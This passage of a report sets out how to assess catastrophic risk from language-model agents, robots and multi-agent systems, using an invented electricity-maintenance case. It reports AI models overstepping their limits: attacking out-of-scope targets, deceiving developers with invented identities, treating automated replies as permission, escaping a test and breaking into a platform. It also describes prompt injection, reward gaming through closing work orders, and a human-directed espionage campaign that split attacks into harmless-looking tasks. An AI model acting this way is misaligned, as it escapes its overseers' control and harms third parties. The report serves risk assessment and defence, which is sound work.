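# Assessing catastrophic risks from embodied and multi-agent language-model systems

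## The systems, the meaning of catastrophe and the steps of an assessment

Assessing catastrophic risk from language-model agents means judging whether an AI system that acts through software or machines could cause a disaster, how it could do so and how likely that is. The practice is new and draws on the safety engineering of aircraft and power stations, computer security and AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, in an industry that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. Some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

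### From model to agent

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can generate, summarise or translate text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The weights need other software to produce any output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses "model" for the trained program and "system" for one or more models combined with the parts that put them to use.

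An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses actions and sees their results as it works towards a goal. It acts through tools, which can be any software interface, such as a shell, a browser, an email account or a robot's command interface. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in the company's programming agent. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no tool call.

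Suppose an engineer asks an agent to book the inspection of a transformer before winter. That request is the goal. The context is all the text the model receives on one pass: the request, standing instructions, a list of tools, and notes from earlier work. The model's first action might be a query to the equipment register, and the result might be an old inspection date and a note about an oil leak. The software keeps both in memory, either in the context or in a file for later use. On the next pass, the model has more information and looks up the crew calendar. A few passes later, the agent tells the engineer "inspection booked", but it has also added a booking to the calendar and scheduled a line to go out of service on Thursday, and those changes have greater consequences than the message.

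*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) puts the same loop into two equations:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the rule π determines the action a from the latest observation o, the memory m and the underlying model θ, and the rule μ updates the memory for the next step. The action therefore depends on more than the model, and the equations leave out the permissions that limit which actions the agent can take. In the same framework, an agent differs from a conversational assistant in that it calls on other systems and changes their state, so its errors pass into records, workflows and later decisions.

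In an embodied system, a model's outputs move a physical machine in one of two ways. An agent can send a command such as "open breaker 14" to a conventional controller, which works out the motion, or a vision-language-action model can turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Either can cause crushed hands, electric shock and broken equipment, which can't be restored from a backup, whereas a deleted work order is usually recoverable.

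A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Two agents that never exchange a message still interact if they book crews from the same calendar. Each may take out of service a line that would be safe to lose on its own, but together they leave a town with only one connection. An examiner who tested either agent alone would find nothing wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls this miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. Its other kinds of failure are conflict between agents whose goals clash and collusion between agents that cooperate when they should not.

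### Two thresholds for catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A live conductor is a hazard, and so is an agent with the authority to energise it. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from ordinary operation to a catastrophe, and a barrier is anything that can stop it, such as a permission limit, a human approval or a physical interlock. These definitions don't specify how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. The assessor has to set that threshold before estimating anything, because a probability has no meaning without a stated severity.

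California has drawn one in law. The state enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

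- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

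The casualty threshold is a policy choice with no natural basis. An earlier draft of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A New York State Senate bill has since used the same lower threshold of 50 people, along with the same $1 billion figure. The California statute also sets no minimum probability, since "foreseeable and material" leaves that to judgement.

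For an assessor of infrastructure, the list of conduct is a bigger problem than the number. If agents scheduled repairs badly, a region lost power in a cold week and 60 people died, the toll would exceed the threshold, yet the incident appears to fit nothing on the list. Nobody would have built a weapon or attacked a computer, no agent would have evaded control, and manslaughter is not among the crimes that count. The narrow scope suits the law, which is aimed at the companies that train the largest models and whose legislative findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But a network operator has to care about deaths from a blackout whatever caused them. It therefore makes sense to keep the numbers and drop the list. Catastrophe, without further qualification, then means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

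Assessors must settle two questions before they can apply even a threshold this simple. The first is whether lost production counts as damage, since a long blackout can cost far more in idle factories than in burnt equipment. The second is what counts as a single incident. Suppose one faulty update leads agents in 30 districts to make the same mistake, and each mistake injures two people. An assessor who treats each mistake as a separate incident finds no catastrophe, while one who treats the update as the incident finds 60 casualties. The second method is better for populations of agents, because a shared cause is what makes large numbers of them dangerous.

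The literature on AI takeover sets a far higher threshold for catastrophe. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) requires that one or more AI systems take control of the world, leaving humans unable to shut them down, and that they use this control in a way that ends in catastrophe. By catastrophe he means outcomes such as human extinction, a large fall in population or a large global deterioration in living conditions. He draws two kinds of scenario from earlier work. In one, a single system quickly gains massive capabilities and overpowers everyone. In the other, people hand more and more of the economy and its critical infrastructure to connected AI systems, until the systems can run without human help and people can no longer take back control.

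The choice between these lines changes which pathways an assessor studies. Under the lower line, an electricity maintenance system could cause a catastrophe by itself, so the assessor needs evidence about switching procedures, permissions and spare capacity. Under the higher line, the same system could only contribute to a gradual catastrophe, so the assessor needs evidence about what AI systems across the whole economy can do and whether people can still take over from them.

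A high threshold for catastrophe can change which risks get attention. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind deal only with significant harm to humanity. They exclude honest mistakes by AI systems, arguing that ordinary safety engineering has already made harm of that size from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because the threshold is so high. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. With a threshold of 50 people, that example would be among the most important risks to assess.

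### Three sources of harm

Harm can come from people who misuse agents, from accidents, and from agents that pursue aims nobody gave them. A blackout, for example, calls for different barriers depending on which of these caused it.

Misuse here means deliberately getting an agent to cause harm. Shah and colleagues define it as something a user does, so their definition covers misuse by a dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's login. But an outsider who isn't a user can also misuse an agent by planting an instruction in a document it will read, a technique called prompt injection.

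In an accident, nobody intends harm and the agent acts on wrong or missing information, as in the overloaded line. Shah and colleagues put structural risks in a separate group. These are harms that arise from interaction between people, organisations and AI systems, and that no single change to one of them would have prevented. Two agents can cause such a harm when each takes out a line whose loss would be harmless on its own. An assessor would most naturally group this case with accidents, since no party is hostile.

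The remaining source is usually called misalignment, a propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce it. Developers may specify an objective that only approximates what they want. For example, if they reward agents for having few overdue work orders, training may favour agents that close orders without doing the repairs. A system may also learn a goal that fits all its training examples but generalises wrongly to new situations. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment only if the system causes it "knowingly", but they extend the word to include a learned "instinctive" bias, so an assessor does not have to decide whether a model has intentions in the human sense.

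How seriously to take this last source is disputed, and the evidence has changed. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The break-in falls well short of permanent loss of control, but it makes unintended aims hard to exclude from an assessment as speculative.

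Reducing one source of risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they hold that techniques that avoid this effect are possible in principle. Their claim concerns future, generally intelligent agents and rests more on argument than measurement, but a simple example shows the mechanism. An agent that carries out every authenticated order exactly might reassure someone worried about misalignment, but it would also obey a thief with a stolen login. Shah and colleagues point out that the sources also mix in practice, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it.

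### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to assess

Developers usually test models, but a deployment decision concerns a whole system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) lists four components of an agent: the language model, tools, instructions and memory. The software that runs the agent's loop matters as much as any of these because it determines which actions are possible, when the agent may loop and where checks take place. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes this point about both reliability and safety. The same attack therefore has different results in different settings. Prompt injection may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) states that it can lead to unauthorised code execution, stolen data or irreversible actions in the world when the target is an agent with tools.

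The following table puts one set of weights into four invented deployments.

| The same model as | What a wrong output can do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| a chat assistant for engineers | mislead a reader | the engineer's judgement |
| one agent that can read maintenance records | produce a bad plan | the person who enters the plan |
| one agent that can also approve outages | take a line out of service at a bad time | scheduling software, the control room |
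| 10,000 such agents with 200 robots | take out many lines in one week, or switch live equipment | whatever barriers still hold when requests arrive by the thousand |

The number of agents alone makes a large difference. If, for illustration, each agent takes 50 consequential actions a day and one action in a million is dangerously wrong, a single agent would make such an error about once in 55 years, and ten thousand agents would make one every two days. Those ten thousand agents would take 500,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action gets through 480 in an eight-hour shift, so checking everything would take more than 1,000 reviewers. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) warns that machine speed rules out meaningful oversight of each decision. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which makes the system look safer than it is, because copies of one model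 tend to go wrong on the same inputs.

Longer runs also make errors more likely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that errors compound over a sequence of steps and that a fault or manipulation can persist undetected between human checkpoints. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors were again independent, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 37% chance of containing no error.

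Test results suggest that a model's good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent or in control of a robot. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 leading models on a broad set of safety tests. Nearly all did well on the established tests for harmful content, and markedly worse on those for autonomous action as agents and control of robots. Some of the gap may arise because the newer tests are harder, and all of them test models without any particular contractor's permissions. Safety training for a model helps in every deployment that uses it, but an operator cannot learn from it whether the agents have access to a substation.

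### The electricity network and the order of work

This report applies each step of an assessment to one invented case, whose figures are also invented. A contractor wants to use 10,000 agents to schedule and approve maintenance on an electricity network. The agents would also direct 200 robots that operate switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect and disconnect parts of the network.

Every repair that takes a line out of service reduces the spare capacity that keeps the network running when something else fails. In one pathway to catastrophe, many agents share a wrong demand forecast and approve repairs on several parallel lines for the same cold week. One of the remaining lines trips, the others overload, and a city is without heating for days. A thief with an operator's login could order the same outages on purpose, and agents rewarded for closing work orders could approve them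 to reduce the number of open orders. A hard limit on how many parallel lines may be out at once would stop all three versions. A robot that energises a line while two people are working on it may kill both, which is far below the threshold for catastrophe. The assessor still records such an event, because the same fault may be part of a longer pathway that does lead to catastrophe.

The assessment then runs as follows, though a finding at any step can send the assessor back to an earlier one.

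1. Work out the agents' reach: everything they can affect with the tools, permissions and connections they have, including those nobody meant to give them.
2. Judge what the 200 robots add, and which harms become possible only once software can move switchgear.
3. Estimate how far an error or a harmful instruction spreads from one agent to others.
4. Check how the agents behave as a group, since tests of one agent cannot show it.
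5. Test the system before deployment and write down what the tests miss.
6. Run a prolonged deployment study, a planned observation of the agents over weeks or months under realistic conditions.
7. Determine what a record without a catastrophe proves, given how much operation anyone has observed.
8. Combine the evidence, pathway by pathway, into an estimate of the risk.
9. Decide whether to deploy, with what limits and in what stages, including any duties that frontier AI laws impose.

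## Working out what an agent can reach through its tools

The assessor starts with what the agents can reach because this limits the damage they can do. An agent with no route to a circuit breaker can't open it, however badly the agent behaves. Listing what the agents should be able to reach is easy, but it is much harder to show that they can't reach anything else.

### Listing tools and following connections

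The contractor's design documents name the tools the agents should use. The assessor needs the ones they could use, so the list has to come from the running system: every program, login and network connection open to the agents, whether or not anyone expects them to use it. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, in which the US standards agency sums up a workshop of about 140 experts, offers several ways to classify tools. They include what a tool can change, how severe and reversible its effects are, how well people can monitor it and how much discretion the agent has. For a catastrophe assessment, four entries per tool are enough:

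- the highest permission, meaning what the login allows, so if the agents may only propose outages but use a login that can approve them, the entry is "approve";
- what the tool connects to, including people who will act on its output;
- whether its effects are reversible, and until when;
- who or what can stop it in time.

The last entry depends on a comparison of times. A person or device can stop an action only if

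t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

If an agent approves an outage on Monday for Thursday, someone who reads the list of scheduled outages every morning has enough time to stop it. When a robot closes a breaker, there is only a fraction of a second to intervene, so only an automatic device counts as a safeguard.

The assessor then follows the connections outward. For each system that a tool can change, the question is which other systems or people act on that change. Those go on the list too, and the assessor repeats the step until nothing new appears. If S₀ is the set of things the agent's tools affect directly, then

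Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {everything that something in Sₙ can change or instruct}

and the agent's reach is the set at which this stops growing. A connection drops out only if something the agent can't alter blocks it, such as a missing cable.

The assessment also needs to cover who can influence an agent through tools that only read. Because of prompt injection, anyone who can write to a mailbox that an agent reads has some influence over the agent. NIST therefore also sorts tools by both how freely they can write and whether they work in a trusted setting. An agent with full control of a computer on the open internet falls in the least constrained category, and such agents are becoming more common. In *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, analysed 177,436 publicly available agent tools. General-purpose tools for open settings grew from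 41% to 50% of downloads. Over 16 months, tools that act, rather than read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, and 90% of them were for software and IT work.

Even specialists misjudge what an agent can reach. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the help of a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router still let the models under test reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. A contractor with an ordinary IT department should expect errors of this kind. One way to look for them is to have AI models search for them, as AISI did on its own cloud systems in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

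### The reach table for the electricity network

All the entries below are invented.

| Tool | Highest permission | Connects to | Is the effect reversible? | Who can stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment register | change any record | planning software, all other agents | yes, but not the decisions that followed from it | a data manager, within days |
| Crew calendar | book or cancel any crew | field staff | until the crew sets out | the depot supervisor |
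| Outage approval | take any line in the region out of service | the control room's switching schedule | until switching starts, then only after hours of work | a control-room engineer, if the list is short enough to read |
| Robot commands | open or close any breaker a robot serves | 200 robots, live equipment | opening a breaker usually is; energising a line with people on it is not | a physical interlock |
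| Email | write to anyone | crews, suppliers, the control room | no | nobody, once it has gone |
| Purchasing | orders of up to $10,000 | suppliers, the bank | until dispatch or payment | the finance team, next working day |
| Shell on a server | run any program the account may run | whatever the server can contact | depends on the program | the security team, if it is watching |

The row for the shell is short but takes the most work. If the server holds an old backup of the outage software's settings that contains an administrator's password, an agent could approve outages without using the approval tool, bypassing any limit built into that tool. If the server can also contact a gateway that engineers use to update protection settings in substations, the agents can reach some of the devices meant to catch their mistakes, so an interlock counts as a barrier only if nobody can reset it over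 the network.

An agent's access in one row of the table can also weaken a safeguard in another. The table lists the control-room engineer as someone who can stop an outage, but the engineer judges whether it is safe by consulting the equipment register, which the agents can edit. If an agent records a damaged line as healthy and then approves an outage on the line beside it, the engineer will see nothing wrong.

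### Irreversible actions at volume

Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the 10,000 agents makes 500 tool calls a day, of which 50 have consequences and the rest are lookups and notes. Together they make 5 million calls a day, so one irreversible error per million calls would mean five errors a day, or about 1,800 a year. That error rate is ten times the one in the earlier example, but it would still be a very good record for one agent.

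How good the agents' error rate is depends on how many of their calls are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held on the electricity network, the agents would take 40,000 irreversible actions a day, and five errors a day would be one in 8,000. At that rate, a human dispatcher who took 30 such decisions each working day would make one error in a little over a year. Most of the agents' errors would be trivial, like an email to the wrong depot. But if one error in 10,000 could start a serious blackout, the agents would make such an error about every five and a half years.

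The 0.8% figure may be far too low for this case. Nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where most work is easy to restore. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could miss sequences that are irreversible even though each step is reversible on its own. For example, an agent might delete an old backup, which does no harm while the live copy exists, and then overwrite the live copy an hour later. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists such "irreversible tool chains" among the ways agents fail.

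The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, but the share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. People also manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is sensible for programmers, who can restore earlier code, but it doesn't help once an agent has closed a circuit breaker.

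### What agents can do with the access they have

What an agent can do with a shell depends on its skill as well as its permissions. The contractor could therefore extend the agents' reach by upgrading to a newer model, without changing any permissions.

METR, a research non-profit, measures this skill as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. Anthropic notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and later models have reached that limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos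 Preview. An assessor should read such a result as a minimum, since it doesn't show whether the model could do a week's work.

The trend is clearer than the latest value. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that the horizon at 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace it would grow about sevenfold in a year, so a reach table from last winter describes much weaker agents than today's. AISI's own tests of hacking skill gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, until Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. These tests also have a ceiling, since their longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

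AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether an agent can carry an attack through a whole network, which single tasks don't show. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to one part of a corporate network and needs 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

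AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to an electricity company. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed there at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If nobody notices the failures, an attacker can keep trying, and at that rate five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on both ranges and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computation used in an attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

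AISI meant Zero Energy, the network with the misconfigured router, to be a much harder test, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. It published the results in December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to its chief executive, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

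These runs had no human defenders either, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC cautions that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation from September, the model found serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. However, the NCSC also thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The contractor would be prudent to assume that a frontier model with a shell may reach anything on the same network that a security team isn't actively defending.

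### Instructions as a barrier

The maintenance agents might attack systems outside their task even if nobody asks them to and their instructions tell them to stay within it. In September 2026, AISI published evidence of this risk from security tests of GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's public release. The tests took place in a simulation with its own imitation internet, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install, on targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote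 the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on other systems.

OpenAI reports nearly the opposite. It found that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. Both findings may be right, because ordinary programming rarely offers a chance to attack, while a hacking test offers little else. A model can therefore behave better on average but worse in rare, extreme cases, which matter more with 10,000 agents. In both tests, a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation. AISI's real tests have also gone wrong, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

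GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the contractor's approval queue gets too long and someone configures it to answer "proceed" after an hour, the last column of the reach table will list a human barrier that no longer exists. A request that gets no answer should be treated as refused.

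### An espionage campaign with human direction

People can also deliberately use an agent's tools to attack others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation and passed them to many copies of the agent, which mostly used standard security-testing tools.

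Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions: from exploring a network to attacking it, from stealing passwords to using them, and from finding data to taking it. In one typical sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could supervise 24 such jobs at once.

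Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions in the campaign, and the operators used them to gather intelligence, not to cause damage. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic's report includes no logs that outsiders could examine, so readers have to trust its account. The company infers the AI's share of the work largely from the speed and pattern of requests, and it can see only the use of its own models. Fabrication is now a poor safeguard, because an agent can often test whether a password works, and the models in the Zero Energy runs reached a goal that AISI could verify.

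For the electricity network, how the group split up its tasks matters more than how many intrusions succeeded. A thief with an operator's login could ask one agent for a list of lines with little spare capacity, another for the dates of cold weather, and a third to approve routine work. A filter that examines each request separately would pass all of them. To catch this, the contractor needs a check on the combined effect on the network, such as a limit on simultaneous outages.

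### Pathways that could cross the threshold

The electricity agents could cause a catastrophe with their authorised tools alone. If they left a city of 600,000 without heating for several days in winter and one person in every 10,000 died, the toll would be 60. Several barriers make this harder: the limit on parallel outages, the control room, protective equipment that disconnects a line before it burns, and crews who can restore supply by hand. The assessor has to check which of these the agents can influence. An outsider using agents faces the same barriers and must also get into the control network. The Cooling Tower result weakens confidence in the security of any system without active defenders. The NCSC advises organisations to take offline any systems they can't effectively scan, patch or monitor, which is hard for utilities because their control equipment is often decades old.

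Water systems offer a similar route, since one treatment plant may supply a whole town. An agent would need permission to change treatment settings, not just read them. Even then, fixed limits in local controllers, sensors on a separate circuit and staff who test samples could each stop the harm. Water also takes time to reach the tap, so people may be able to act before it arrives. A plant would lose much of that protection if it let one agent both change the settings and report the test results.

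In finance, the likelier way to reach the threshold is through $1 billion in losses added up across many agents. With a purchasing limit of $10,000 a day each, 10,000 agents could together spend $1 billion in ten days. With a limit of $100,000, they could do so in one day. Banks can usually delay or question payments, and exchanges can halt trading, but some new tools remove the delay. AISI found that the number of tool servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, with a concentration in cryptocurrency, where transactions may be irreversible. Assessors also need to decide beforehand whether a bad trade counts as damage, since someone else gains what the trader loses.

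A biological laboratory run by software could cause the greatest harm, because an infection can spread after the experiment has ended. It also requires the most physical steps between a tool call and a casualty. Someone has to supply materials, the experiment has to work, and the result has to leave the building. Suppliers can screen orders and staff can control what goes in and out, but these protections weaken if agents place the orders and robots do the handling. There is little public evidence on agents in laboratories. In Anthropic's sample, one group of calls concerned moving containers of reactive chemicals, but the company couldn't tell which actions were simulated. AISI has tested an earlier safeguard, removing dangerous data before training biological models that anyone can download. It worked, but a user may be able to undo the effect with further training.

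Safeguards inside the model, such as refusals and filters, protect against all these routes when the attacker depends on a developer's service. They do much less once a comparable model is free to download, because its user can remove them. In 2026, AISI found that leading downloadable models trailed the frontier in hacking skill by four to seven months, though it doesn't claim that they will match the frontier's most recent gains as quickly.

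The contractor has more control over what the agents can reach. They don't need a shell to schedule maintenance. Separate logins for proposing and approving outages would prevent an agent from approving its own, and limits on purchases and outages could apply to the whole population instead of to each agent. The robot interface has to stay because operating switchgear is part of the agents' job.

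## Judging what robotic control adds

Control-room operators can already open and close many breakers remotely, and an agent that can send those commands doesn't need a robot. The 200 robots let the agents also operate equipment that previously needed a person on site, such as a hand-cranked isolator, a switch that separates a line from the rest of the network so that people can work on it. To judge how much this adds, the assessor has to know how a robot turns a written instruction into movement and whether many robots could go wrong together.

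### From words to movement

In a common design, the planner is a language model that can also interpret images. It breaks an instruction into steps and passes each step to either a skill library (a set of movements that engineers prepared beforehand) or a vision-language-action model. A low-level controller then computes motor commands many times a second. The final component is a physical safeguard that doesn't depend on any of this software, such as an emergency stop or a lock that holds a switch in place while the line behind it is live.

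Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, follows this pattern. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that developers register the movement model as a tool, much as they would a calendar for an office agent. The planner calls the tool, watches the video feed and moves on when it judges the step complete. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), the movement model can control a whole humanoid, including a five-fingered hand.

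Other arrangements exist. Anthropic distinguishes four ways in which a language model can control a robot:

- in direct control, the model chooses forces or other low-level actions at every step;
- in programmatic control, it writes a program that then runs the robot;
- in policy control, it gives instructions to a movement model that someone has already trained;
- in reinforcement learning supervision, it trains a new movement model and puts that to work.

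The contractor's choice among these affects what anyone can check in advance, because an engineer can read a program before it runs, but direct control produces no program to read. Delay also affects direct control the most. Anthropic paused its simulator while the models were computing, since slow reactions alone would otherwise have made many direct-control tests fail. The delay is large even for the best planners. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often than a specialised movement model called π0.5 but took about 285 times as long per call. If a worker steps in front of the arm while the planner is still computing, only the faster links can respond.

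The table follows one invented instruction, "open isolator 14", down the chain. An isolator isn't built to interrupt a current, so opening one under load can produce an electric arc that burns anyone nearby.

| Link | Its task | A possible failure | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | put the steps in order | leaves out the check that the breaker is open | switching rules in separate software |
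| Skill library or vision-language-action model | find the handle and turn it | turns the handle of isolator 15 | a padlock on isolator 15 |
| Low-level controller | move the arm along a path | hits a person standing in the path | limits on force and speed |
| Physical limit | block a forbidden movement | a technician disabled it last month | an inspection |

An error early in the chain can pass through the later links without any of them malfunctioning. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how one misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. If the camera misreads "15" as "14", the arm may carry out a correct plan perfectly on the wrong isolator. Collision avoidance doesn't prevent this. Zhu and colleagues point out that a collision-free path can still end with an electronic device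 in water.

Recognising when a step is finished is another weak point. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time, which they present as better than competing models. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. This accuracy may be enough for pouring coffee, but a crew may start work on a power line if the planner reports its isolator as fully open. That report should therefore come from a position sensor on the isolator, not from the planner's reading of a video.

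### Safety tests of planners and robots

Researchers have tested parts of this chain separately, and some have recently tested the whole loop. The most systematic evidence on planning comes from Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. They built 12,279 tasks in a formal planning language that lists the objects, the permitted actions and the goal. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby, and it can do so by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer. The description mentions the child but doesn't label either action as dangerous, so the model has to work that out. A program then executes the plan and counts the dangers, so the test doesn't rely on another AI model as judge.

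The main results cover 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among workable plans, 81.4% of those from GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting were safe, compared with 48.2% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separated skill from caution. Let F be the share of tasks with a workable plan, and let I be the share in which the model's plan avoids danger, whether or not the plan would work. The share of tasks completed safely, S, is then close to the product of the two:

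S ≈ F × I

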